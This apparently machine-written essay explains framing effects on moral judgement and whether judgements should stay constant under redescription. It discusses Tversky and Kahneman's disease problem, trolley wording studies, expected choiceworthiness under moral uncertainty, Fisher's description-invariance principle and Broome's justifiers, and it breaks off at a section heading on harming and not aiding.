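# Moral uncertainty and framing: whether moral judgements should stay constant when a question is redescribed

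## Frames, moral judgements and moral uncertainty

A framing effect is a difference in judgement or choice that comes only from how someone presents a case, while the facts of the case stay as they were. The best-known example comes from two psychologists, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease with an expected toll of 600 deaths, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 students read these options:

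- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 people and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody.

Another group, of 155, read the same story with different options:

- Under programme C, 400 people die.
- Under programme D, there is a 1/3 probability that nobody dies and a 2/3 probability that all 600 people die.

In the group that read about lives saved, 72% chose A and 28% chose B. In the group that read about deaths, 22% chose C and 78% chose D.

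Yet A and C are the same programme, because if 200 of the 600 people at risk live, the other 400 die. B and D are also the same, since each gives a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. As McDonald, Graves and colleagues point out in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021), anyone who favours A should therefore favour C, unless there is a morally relevant difference between the two, meaning one that can justify different moral verdicts.

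Tversky and Kahneman traced the reversal to the way people value gains and losses. People measure an outcome from a neutral starting point, they proposed, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. If the starting point is 600 deaths, survivors are gains. If it is no deaths at all, the dead are losses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or about 8.2, so the sure programme looks better. Counted as losses, 400 certain deaths come to −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to about −16.3, and now the gamble looks better. (Their full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which this sketch leaves out.)

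Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians as among the students. Different people answered each version (a between-subject design), so no single respondent gave contradictory answers. The inconsistency is between two groups who had no reason to differ except the wording. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) later described such preferences as contrary to the "invariance criterion of rational choice", which roughly requires that a change of description should not change a preference.

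Framing also affects judgements about moral dilemmas that involve no gamble. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading towards five workmen, and someone can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave participants the same life-and-death dilemmas, worded for half of them in terms of killing and for the other half in terms of saving. The wording strongly influenced their answers. Demaree-Cotton explains in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014) that people are more likely to agree with pulling the lever when it is described as saving the five than when it is described as killing the one, even though both groups know that five will live and one will die.

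Petrinovich and O'Neill also varied the order and context of their dilemmas and concluded that framing effects did not always appear and were not always large. Still, experimenters now take precautions against the influence of the words "kill" and "save". *Moral judgment reloaded*, which validated a set of dilemmas for research, used both words in the description of each case but neither in the question that followed. In the case of an injured passenger weighing down a rescue helicopter, for example, the question was about *throwing* the passenger out and *keeping* everyone else in the air.

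### What counts as a frame

A frame is a way of presenting a case (its wording, order or grouping) that leaves the facts unchanged. The disease problem and the trolley case both vary the wording. An order effect occurs when a person's judgement of a case depends on which cases they judged before it.

The effect of grouping is easiest to see with money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether the person wins or loses. When another 86 people saw these two combined options as a single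 decision, all of them chose the better one, though the amounts and chances were the same.

Tversky and Kahneman used the word differently. For them a "decision frame" was the chooser's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies, which depends partly on the wording of the problem and partly on the chooser's norms, habits and character. An experimenter can control the wording but can only guess at the conception a reader forms from it. Thomas (2008), in *The Non-moral Basis of Cognitive Biases of Moral Intuitions*, suggests that many framing effects on moral intuitions occur because the wording changes what readers take the non-moral facts to be, or which of them they notice.

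Changing the facts of a case is different from reframing it. If one group reads about five workmen on the track and another reads about fifteen, the groups have judged different cases, and it may be perfectly sensible for their answers to differ. McDonald and colleagues used this example to show what they would exclude when they pooled the published experiments. Many changes of fact are morally irrelevant, however. Nobody would think that painting the trolley green affects whether one should pull the lever. So "same frame" and "no morally relevant difference" are separate ideas, and a person can go wrong by responding to an irrelevant fact as well as by responding to a frame.

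Researchers sometimes extend the term "framing effect" to influences from the surroundings of the person judging. McDonald and colleagues count the influence of a bad smell in the room as a "circumstantial" framing effect, which they distinguish from the "presentational" kind. The narrower definition excludes the smell because, although it may well distort a verdict, it is not part of how anyone presents the case.

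The line between frame and fact looks easy to draw when only the wording changes, at least in the trolley case. Demaree-Cotton compares the difference between the "kill" and "save" versions to hearing the case read aloud in a Scottish accent. Someone who thinks it wrong to turn the trolley must surely think it wrong in the Scottish telling too, and Demaree-Cotton holds that the choice between "kill" and "save" is just as irrelevant. But the accent is an easier case, because "kill" and "save" perhaps suggest something about what the agent is doing, and an accent does not.

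### Judgements, choices, intuitions and commitments

Experiments on framing collect several kinds of response, some more relevant to morality than others. A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is right, wrong, permitted or required, or that an outcome is good or bad. A choice is a selection among options, which a person may make for non-moral reasons or against her own moral judgement. For example, someone can think that she ought to pull the lever in a trolley problem but find that she could not do it.

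By this standard, the disease problem is an awkward leading example for research on moral framing, because respondents are asked which programme they would favour, which is a preference. Demaree-Cotton excluded studies that asked people only for a choice, a preference or a prediction of how they would act. McDonald and colleagues adopted a similar exclusion but kept the disease problem. Their rule for medical cases suggests why: they excluded patients' decisions about their own care but counted medical decisions on behalf of someone else as moral judgements. Treating a choice about 600 strangers the same way seems defensible. Even so, the 72% and 22% figures show what people would favour, which is only indirect evidence of what they think is right.

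A moral intuition is a moral judgement that a person has not inferred from other beliefs. Most people who feel that it would be wrong to execute an innocent man to prevent a riot have not derived this from a theory. Philosophers disagree about whether an intuition is a belief or only a "seeming", an appearance of truth that a person might later reject, as one rejects an optical illusion. The experiments cannot settle this. They record a participant's answer but not how the participant reached it, which is why McDonald and colleagues write of moral judgements where others write of intuitions.

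Finally, an ethical commitment is a moral judgement or principle that an agent has adopted as a standing guide to action. A doctor who has resolved never to deceive her patients has a commitment, and she applies it to cases she has not yet met. Her reaction to a single vignette on a questionnaire is a judgement, but it may not be a commitment. A judgement that shifts with the wording is a bigger problem when she has built a policy on it than when it concerns a hypothetical trolley case, because her patients' cases will be described to her in many different ways.

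### Moral uncertainty

Few people are certain enough about what to do in the trolley case to dismiss the effect of the wording as noise. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but she does not know whether she is free to buy the meal, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. This is moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right or good that would remain even for someone who knew all the non-moral facts.

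The disease problem involves both kinds of uncertainty. The one-third probability concerns what will happen, and better science might improve the estimate. An official who fully accepts the figure can still be unsure whether it is right to give up 200 certain survivors for a chance of saving everyone, and more epidemiology will not resolve that doubt.

Philosophers describe this state of mind with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A person's credences in rival moral theories add up to 1 if the theories exclude one another and cover all the possibilities. Someone might have a credence of 0.6 in a theory that forbids killing one person to save five and 0.4 in a theory that requires it. Few people could state such figures with confidence, but MacAskill and colleagues say that their argument does not depend on the exact values. They think most people should spread their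 credence more widely than they are inclined to, because ethics is hard, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. In the psychological research they cite, subjects who call themselves 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time.

Each theory also assigns every option a choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing that option according to the theory. Some theories may only rank the options. Others also imply how much better one option is than another, and where they do, a person can weigh how much is at stake on each theory as well as how likely the theory is to be true. The expected choiceworthiness of an option is the average of its choiceworthiness over the theories, with each theory weighted by the person's credence in it. For an option A and theories T₁ to Tₙ:

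EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Here C(T₁) is the credence in theory T₁, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to T₁. Under the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, the agent should choose the option for which this sum is highest. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes this rule as handling moral uncertainty the way expected value theory handles uncertainty about facts.

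MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the sum with a case. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50, or Charlotte to 100. If Susan splits it, each would reach 49. Susan is sure that she should add up welfare, but she has 50% credence that a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and 50% that it has the same value as a human's.

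| Option | Chimpanzee welfare has no value (credence 0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare has full value (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug has by far the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5. It is also the only option that Susan knows is not the best, since each theory ranks another option slightly above it. But it comes close to the best on both theories, whereas giving all of the drug to one patient risks a serious wrong. Splitting has the highest expected choiceworthiness even if Susan's credence is not evenly divided, as long as her credence in the full value of chimpanzee welfare is between about 0.02 and 0.96.

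The arithmetic is this simple because both theories give a unit of human welfare the same value, so their numbers are on one scale. Many pairs of theories share no such unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of someone torn between utilitarianism, which counts leaving the trolley alone as a net loss of four lives, and a theory that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent. It is hard to say whether the four deaths are worse according to utilitarianism than the killing is according to the prohibition, and without an answer we cannot average the two theories' values. Partly for this reason, some philosophers prefer other rules, such as acting on the theory one has the most credence in.

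Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject the whole enterprise, holding that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on her doubts about them. Weatherson objects that an agent who adjusts her conduct to her moral doubts cares about rightness as such, when she should care about what makes acts right, such as the welfare of the people affected. Their opponents reply that people have to decide with the beliefs they have. Susan cannot consult the true moral theory before the patients die, and it does seem somewhat reckless to act entirely on one view when she is evenly divided.

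If that reply is right, the source of a person's credences and the way she describes her options both matter a good deal, and framing can interfere with both. Someone who reads about killing the one may give more credence to a prohibition on killing than if she had read about saving the five. The sum will then favour a different act, although she has learned nothing new about the case. This raises the questions of whether a person's moral judgement should stay constant when only the frame changes, and what someone who is unsure about morality should do when hers does not.

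## The requirement that judgement not vary with description

Description invariance requires a person to evaluate the same thing in the same way however it is described. Kahneman and Tversky took framing effects to violate this requirement. Decision theorists have mostly thought it too obvious to need defending. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman ranked the main assumptions behind expected utility theory by their appeal and put invariance first, as the one that every theorist accepts. But people often do not know that two descriptions fit the same thing, and it would be harsh to call them irrational for evaluating it differently as a result. An exact statement of the requirement has to excuse differences that come from such ignorance without excusing every difference.

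Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, builds a statement of this requirement in steps. She starts with an agent who is perfectly rational and knows everything, and who therefore evaluates any object the same way under every description. An object may be a person, a property or a state of affairs, and a description may be a name, a predicate or a whole sentence. Fisher's example is the Roman orator Cicero, whom English writers used to call Tully. An omniscient agent cannot rate Cicero's oratory above Tully's, because she knows that both names belong to one man and knows everything about his speeches.

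Suppose a history student admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline, thinks little of many of Tully's legal defences, and has never learned that Cicero and Tully are the same man. He rates Cicero higher than Tully, but his opinions are coherent given what he knows. Fisher therefore considers an exception, under which the agent evaluates the object the same way under both descriptions *unless she does not know that they describe the same object*.

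That exception is too generous. Fisher imagines a customer who tries on several dresses, the last of which is yellow and, though she does not know it, made by Givenchy. The personal shopper might ask how "the yellow one" fits or how "the Givenchy one" fits. If the customer would give the dress a better rating in answer to the question about Givenchy, her ignorance does not excuse her. She has had the dress on, and the name of a prestigious brand is no evidence about how it fits. Fisher calls this snobbery. The student is in a different position, because he believes that there were two orators with two bodies of work, and the quality of the work is a good reason to rate one orator above another. Fisher's next version accordingly has three conditions, and the exception applies only when all of them hold. An agent evaluates any given object in the same way under alternative descriptions unless:

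- (a) she does not know that the descriptions share an object, so that
- (b) she believes that they may refer to distinct objects with distinct properties, and
- (c) those properties, if they obtained, would justify different evaluations.

Moral cases fit the same pattern. Oedipus thinks it permissible to marry the queen of Thebes and monstrous to marry his mother, not knowing that they are the same woman. He meets all three conditions. Suppose instead that a magistrate thinks a theft worse when she hears that "a docker" committed it than when she hears that "the alderman's nephew" did, unaware that the thief is both. Condition (c) fails, since neither fact about the thief makes the theft any worse. Fisher uses clear examples and does not try to say in general which properties would justify a different evaluation. People often disagree about this in ethics, and some philosophers make the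 answer part of their account of when two options count as one.

### An argument for invariance in ethics

Fisher's principle belongs to the theory of rational choice. A parallel argument in ethics can start from premises about right and wrong:

1. Rewording a case does not change which act is right.
2. Contrary verdicts on one act, such as "right" and "wrong", cannot both be true.
3. An agent who knows that two descriptions pick out one act is committed to one verdict on it.

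It follows that someone who knows that "saving the five" and "killing the one" describe the same pull of the lever should judge it the same way under both descriptions. If she doesn't, her judgements are incoherent. Without the premise that she knows this, the argument would show only that she has made a mistake somewhere, as the history student has.

The premise that rewording never changes which act is right concerns only the words used to describe a case to the person judging it. A doctor who tells a frightened patient that nine in ten survive an operation, rather than that one in ten die, may be doing something kinder or more manipulative, but those words are part of the act being judged. Whether to say them is a separate question from whether to operate. The premise also concerns only rewording that keeps the facts. "Someone pulls a lever" is a true description of the trolley case, but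 it leaves out every death, and a verdict may properly change when a fuller description includes them. Moral theories that assess an act under the description its agent had in mind pose a harder challenge and need separate treatment.

Moral dilemmas raise an objection to the claim that contrary verdicts cannot both be true. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, recall Sartre's student, who is torn between leaving France to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. Some philosophers would say that leaving is both required of him and forbidden to him. Even if they are right, invariance still holds, because "both required and forbidden" is then the correct verdict and should stay the same however anyone describes his departure.

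McKenzie and colleagues argue that invariance assumes a rational person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options she either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If her values are too imprecise to rank two options, or conflict with no settled way of deciding between them, she may take one option under one frame and the other under another without ever choosing something worse. This is a good defence of choices that vary with the frame, but a much weaker defence of verdicts that vary, because a person who holds under one frame that programme A is better, and under another that it is worse, has made two claims of which at least one is false. If the programmes really are unranked, both claims are false.

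The argument so far assumes that moral judgements are beliefs. Many philosophers hold instead that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval or a resolve to act, and does not represent a fact, correctly or incorrectly. On that view the premise about truth does not apply, and the argument needs a substitute for it. The natural substitute is that contrary attitudes to the same act cannot both guide conduct. For example, nobody can carry out both a resolve to pull the lever and a resolve to leave it alone. Fisher, who credits John Broome with a similar thought, grounds invariance in this way for agents in general, arguing that someone with inconsistent attitudes towards a single thing could not make many kinds of ordinary decisions.

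The requirement is weaker when it applies to attitudes instead of beliefs. People can admire the courage of an act and deplore its result without error, so only the overall attitude that settles what to do has to stay constant. When two resolves conflict, the fault lies in the combination, and it takes some further argument to show which to give up, whereas with conflicting beliefs, one of them is false and there is a fact to find out.

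The premise commits the agent to one verdict under both descriptions, but she need not have reached it yet. Someone who is unsure whether to pull the lever can satisfy the premise by being equally unsure under both descriptions. She may also fail to notice some inconsistencies. Fisher grants that her principle may need further refinement for agents who don't work out everything that follows from what they believe. Subtracting 200 from 600 is easy, but two long descriptions of a hospital budget could be equivalent without any reader noticing.

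### Hare and universalizability

A related requirement comes from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who took moral judgements to be prescriptions but still held them to strict standards of consistency. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argued that moral judgements are universalizable: whoever judges that one person ought to do something must make the same judgement about anyone whose situation has the same universal properties, meaning properties that one can state without naming a particular individual. In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B would like to say that he ought to send A to prison. If the two cases are otherwise alike, B must then accept that C ought to send him to prison, which he is unlikely to do.

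Universalizability requires the same judgement of two acts that are alike, while description invariance requires the same judgement of one act under different descriptions. Since an act shares all its properties with itself, someone who knowingly judges it right under one description and wrong under another also violates Hare's requirement. But someone can satisfy invariance and still violate universalizability. B could make an exception of himself by condemning his own imprisonment and approving of A's, yet hold to both verdicts however the cases are worded.

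Hare's universalizability requirement also needs a further premise to rule out framing effects. Someone could adopt the principle "pull the lever when you hear the case in terms of saving", which names no individual and could be applied to everybody. The principle fails because the wording of a report is not a morally relevant property of the act. This is again the claim that rewording should not change a judgement, and it does not follow from universalizability.

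### Numbers that mean "at least"

The argument applies only where the agent takes both descriptions to fit the same thing. Experimenters usually assume that their participants do. For example, people rate a basketball player more highly when they read that he made 40% of his shots last season than when they read that he missed 60%. Fisher points out that this would be reasonable if they read the figures as minimums, because a player who made *at least* 40% may have made more, whereas a player who missed at least 60% made at most 40%.

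The psychologist David Mandel has argued that many people read the disease problem in this way. In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) calls the usual argument that its two versions are equivalent "proof by arithmetic". Subtracting 200 from 600 shows that they are equivalent only if every figure is exact. In a 2014 experiment, Mandel gave people a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region and then asked what they had taken "200" or "400" to mean. Of those who answered, 64% chose "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read the number as a minimum. When Mandel stated the sure option in full, saying that 200 people would be saved *and* 400 would not, only 24% still read the figure as a minimum, and the framing did not affect people's choices.

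If Mandel is right, most participants who switched programmes did nothing incoherent, because saving at least 200 people is better than losing at least 400. But the evidence is mixed. In another experiment, Mandel inserted "exactly" before the numbers. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure programme in the version about saving and 26% in the version about deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *"Exactly"*, repeated the procedure with about two and a half times as many people and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn used "exactly" in a yearly classroom version, and over two years 63% of 250 students chose to save 200 people for sure in one frame, while 25% chose to let 400 die in the other.

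McKenzie and colleagues add that the "at least" reading is implausible for gambles over sums of money, which produce similar reversals. Philosophers also dispute whether the number words in the disease problem allow this reading. Fisher (2020) argues that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary between semantics (what words mean) and pragmatics (what speakers convey by using them). So the "at least" reading probably excuses some participants, but it can hardly explain the whole effect.

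### The reflection test

In response to doubts about how people interpret the problems, Tversky and Kahneman proposed what is now known as the reflection test. Under this test, if a decision maker would, on reflection, view two presentations as descriptions of the same problem, the presentations should lead her to the same choice "even without the benefit of such reflection".

One of their examples concerns treatment for lung cancer. Some respondents read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Others read that 10 die during surgery or soon after it, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of five years. Both groups chose between surgery and radiation therapy, for which they had figures in the same form. Of those who read about survival, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who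 read about deaths, and the wording affected experienced physicians as much as patients. Although each respondent saw only one version, anyone who compared the two could see that they matched, and by the reflection test that is enough to make the difference in choices irrational.

Fisher rejects the test, at least until someone produces better evidence for it. Evaluating a player from one sentence is a different task from comparing two sentences to decide whether their difference matters, and people may interpret the words differently in each. A reader who sees "made 40%" next to "missed 60%" can guess that the experimenter has described one fact in two ways, and so takes both figures as exact. When she saw only "made 40%", it may have been more natural to read it as "made at least 40%". Her later view does not show that her earlier rating was unreasonable, given how she read the sentence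 then.

Fisher answers the objection that people would notice and report a change in interpretation by suggesting that they may have no access to their own interpretations. Their answers could then look inconsistent even to themselves, although each was reasonable when they gave it. She calls the proposal speculative. Its drawback is that if interpretations can shift without anyone noticing, almost any reversal could be explained as a reasonable change of interpretation. Experiments like Mandel's, which at least ask people how they read the words, are therefore more useful than another demonstration that answers change.

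For moral purposes, the test may also be too lenient. As Kahneman later explained it, the decision maker determines whether the differences between two problems are important enough to justify different choices, so the magistrate who still thinks, after careful reflection, that a docker's theft is worse would pass. Many people do endorse their own framing effects. In experiments by Deborah Frisch (1993), which McKenzie and colleagues cite, between 31% and 53% of those whose answers to the disease problem changed with the frame did not then say that the two versions should be treated the same. In their own study, McKenzie and colleagues asked people how reasonable it was to respond differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. People who had done so gave an average of 1.3, compared with 0.1 among those who had not. Hearing arguments for and against invariance barely changed either group's ratings.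 These findings undermine Kahneman and Tversky's report that people wish to obey invariance even as they violate it. They do not show that people are right to respond differently, which depends on whether they have a reason for the difference.

Fisher concludes from the discussion that condition (a) should be amended to require that the agent not know that the descriptions, *as she interprets them in the context of evaluation*, refer to the same object. Someone who reads both basketball figures as minimums then falls under the exception, regardless of what she would say if she saw both sentences together.

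### What a choice of words conveys

If everybody reads the figures as exact, the two descriptions of the player are logically equivalent, because neither can be true without the other. But a listener can still learn something from the speaker's choice between them. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that framing effects are irrational only if the frames are also *information equivalent*, which means that listeners can infer nothing relevant to their choice from which frame the speaker selected. Speakers tend to mention whatever has increased relative to some reference point. For example, they are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full before, and listeners who hear "half empty" tend to infer that it was.

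Similarly, a scout who says that a player made 40% of his shots suggests that 40% is rather good. An experiment by Leong and colleagues (2017), which McKenzie and colleagues describe, tested whether this inference could produce the framing effect by itself. One group read only how many shots the player "made" or only how many he "missed", and showed the usual effect, rating his value to a team more highly after reading "made". A second group read the same sentences but estimated how a typical player performs, and those who had read "made" gave lower estimates. Each member of a third group received one of these estimates, along with a description saying that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. Although they all saw both percentages, they rated the player more highly when their estimate came from someone who had read "made". In a further experiment, the effect was much smaller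 among people who knew a lot about basketball, who presumably had less need to infer what a normal shooting record is.

Fisher's principle needs one more exception to accommodate this. If a player's standing relative to others is part of his performance, her existing conditions already cover the case. If his performance is only the proportion of shots he made, the two frames describe one object and the principle would condemn a sensible inference. To avoid having to decide, Fisher adds a second set of conditions. The agent may also evaluate the object differently if:

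- (d) she does not know that the object's context is the same under each description,
- (e) she believes that there may be distinct contexts with distinct properties, and
- (f) those properties, if they obtained, would justify different evaluations.

This final version does not excuse everyone. In *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, Leong (2020) told some of 439 students that a computer had picked the wording at random, and the rest that a fellow recruiter had chosen it. A random choice carries no information about how good 40% is, yet "made" raised the ratings about equally in both groups. Leong suggests that the inference is too fast and automatic for explicit knowledge to suppress. In a later experiment, pairs of students played a repeated guessing game about how full two cups were. When the speaker scored points for the listener's wrong guesses, listeners stopped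 responding systematically to the wording. It seems people can learn to disregard a frame more easily through experience than by being told about it. Drawing inferences from wording serves people well in conversation, but the students who were told that a computer had picked it at random had no good reason to do so.

The defence is also of limited use in the moral cases. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown it to work for the disease problem, where both programmes get the same wording, so the wording would somehow have to signal that one is better than the other. In the trolley case, the listener already knows the outcome, like the customer who has tried on the dress, so she doesn't need to infer it from the wording. "Kill the one" might still reveal that the speaker disapproves, which is some evidence that the act is wrong if she thinks the speaker is a good judge of such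 matters. An experimenter who assigns the wording at random gives her no such evidence, although she may not know the wording was random.

### How the order of questions can fix a verdict

Some framing effects will remain after these allowances. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, offer a logical model of what has gone wrong in the agent when they do. The agent considers a series of propositions one at a time, and the order in which she does so is her *decision path*. For each proposition she has an *initial disposition*, which is whether she would accept it if she considered it alone. At each step she follows a simple rule:

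- If the propositions she has already accepted entail the new one, or entail its negation, she accepts what they entail, whatever her disposition was.
- Otherwise she follows her disposition.

Her dispositions are *implicitly inconsistent* with respect to a proposition *p* if she is disposed to accept every member of one consistent set of propositions that entails *p*, and every member of another consistent set that entails not-*p*. She need not be disposed to accept both *p* and not-*p* themselves. The central theorem, which List had proved earlier, concerns when her verdict depends on the order:

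> There is a path on which the agent accepts *p* and another on which she accepts not-*p* if and only if her initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent with respect to *p*.

To prove this, suppose that she is disposed to accept every member of two consistent sets of propositions, one entailing *p* and the other not-*p*. If she starts with the first set, she accepts all of it, because its members do not conflict, and must then accept *p*. If she starts with the second, she must accept not-*p* for the same reason. Conversely, whatever she accepts on a path follows from the dispositions she has acted on along that path, and these are consistent with one another, so opposite verdicts on two paths require two such sets.

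Gold and List apply this to the disease problem. Their agent believes the facts about both programmes and is disposed to accept two moral principles. One is that saving some people for certain is preferable to risking saving nobody. The other is that a chance that nobody dies is preferable to the certain death of some people. Neither principle looks outrageous, and she may never have noticed that they conflict.

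| Step | Path that begins with lives saved | Path that begins with deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sure programme saves some people for certain | The sure programme consigns some people to certain death |
| 2 | The gamble risks saving nobody | The gamble offers a chance that nobody dies |
| 3 | Certain rescue is preferable to a risk of saving nobody | A chance that nobody dies is preferable to certain deaths |
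| 4 | So the sure programme is preferable | So the gamble is preferable |

She accepts every line in whichever column she follows. Thinking for longer would not help her. If she takes the path about lives saved and then considers the principle against certain deaths, her earlier conclusion is a counterexample to it. The rule then requires her to reject the principle, though she would have accepted it had it come up first. Gold and List mention that an agent could follow a different rule and revise her earlier judgements in the light of the new one. The later principle would then prevail, so the order would still matter.

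The theorem shows only that such an agent *can* reach opposite verdicts. A framing effect occurs only if the two wordings also lead her to take different paths. Gold and List find it plausible that talk of lives saved brings the facts and principles about saving to mind first, but they say that this needs more research. Their example also depends on principles that hold without exception. If someone thinks only that saving people for certain counts in favour of a programme, and that people dying for certain counts against it, her principles are consistent and don't settle the ranking. If her verdict changes with the wording, it is more likely because the wording changes how much weight she gives each consideration.

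Where the model fits, the fault lies in the agent's principles and not in her sensitivity to words. She could train herself to translate every problem into one standard wording, and her answers would then agree, but only because she would always meet the same principle first. To remove the inconsistency, she has to give up or qualify one of the two principles, and the invariance requirement is no guide to which. She may not know that she has an implicit inconsistency, since finding it means working out what all her judgements jointly entail.

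## When two descriptions pose the same moral question

Anyone who accuses a person of violating invariance must assume that nothing relevant changed between her two verdicts. Fisher's principle does not specify which differences would justify different evaluations, and in ethics that is itself a moral question. Demaree-Cotton notes that what counts as a frame depends on assumptions about moral relevance. People who disagree about whether killing is worse than letting die may also disagree about whether an experiment shows that its participants made an error.

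People can disagree about whether a difference between two acts is morally relevant only if the acts differ in some fact. If two descriptions fit a single act, the act has the same properties under both, so there is no difference to disagree about. For example, pulling the lever saves five people and kills one, even if a speaker mentions only one of these outcomes. But it isn't always obvious whether two descriptions fit one act or two.

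### Differences that justify a preference

Decision theorists face a version of this problem when they decide whether two outcomes count as the same. One of their basic requirements is that preferences be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. In John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), a man called Maurice seems to be an exception. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn the mountains down. His preferences are circular, yet he has a sensible reason for each.

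The usual remedy is to describe the outcomes more finely. Staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If staying at home counts as two outcomes, depending on what Maurice turned down, he has four things to rank and the circle disappears:

home (instead of Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (instead of mountaineering)

Unfortunately, anyone can use this remedy. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor named Herb whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each company when he sees it next to another. He can claim that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, which makes his preferences transitive too. If any set of preferences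 can be made transitive this way, the transitivity requirement rules nothing out.

Broome distinguishes two outcomes if and only if some difference between them would make it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If it is cowardly to stay at home instead of going mountaineering, the cowardice is a justifier, since it makes staying at home worse. Appearing next to Volkswagen is not a justifier, because it doesn't affect what Fiat shares will earn. Alternatively, Herb could count as many outcomes as he likes, as long as he is indifferent between any two that do not differ in a justifier. Broome treats the two conditions as essentially the same.

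Broome intended this as a challenge to moderate followers of David Hume, who hold that combinations of preferences can be irrational but no single preference can be. Anyone who forbids Herb to prefer Fiat in one pairing over Fiat in another is criticising a single preference. But Broome argues that without a prohibition of this kind, the moderate Humean's rules about combinations rule out nothing.

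In *Rational preference*, James Dreier (1996) hoped to defend decision theory on Humean lines. He accepts the finer outcomes but looks for their justification in the agent's other preferences. Maurice prefers home (instead of Rome) to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so by transitivity he must also prefer home (instead of Rome) to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means turning it down. But he can imagine the choice by asking which he would prefer if staying at home were not cowardly. If he would still go mountaineering, cowardice did not make the difference, and his preferences are irrational.

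This test rules out circular preferences in people who have not noticed the circle or do not care how the options are paired. Filipović objects that it does not rule out Herb's, because he really dislikes Fiat only when it appears next to Volkswagen and so can easily have the required imaginary preferences. Broome's principle is stricter but harder to apply. In another of Filipović's cases, Maurice would stay at home and watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Whether this feeling justifies his preference depends on whether it makes staying at home worse, which is hard to decide without already knowing whether he may reasonably treat the two evenings as different. Filipović concludes that no constraint on redescription is both principled and strict enough, and suggests that we stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity is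 not required in every domain.

The Humean objection to justifiers has less force in ethics. Humeans don't want a theory of rationality to include claims about what is worth caring about, but moral judgements already include such claims. Someone who treats a difference as morally relevant in one case must also treat it as relevant in others. A magistrate who thinks a theft is worse because a docker committed it must apply this to all dockers, including the one who is also the alderman's nephew. That thief is a docker however he is described, so even on the magistrate's own view he should get one verdict. Broome's principle doesn't settle whether occupation matters, but under it the magistrate can't use the man's job to justify giving him two verdicts.

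Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, raises a similar doubt about the disease problem. Decision theorists assume that the description of a problem includes everything the agent cares about, but Mamou points out that their theory gives no way to check this. Calling people inconsistent for switching programmes assumes that "be saved" and "not die" are equivalent, but people may care about more than the number who live. They might, for example, think it especially good for people to survive because somebody rescued them. But the programme that lets 400 people die also rescues the other 200, so a concern for rescue would count in its favour in both versions. That concern could excuse the switch only for readers who did not realise that the programme saved the 200 survivors.

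### The dispute over harming and not aiding

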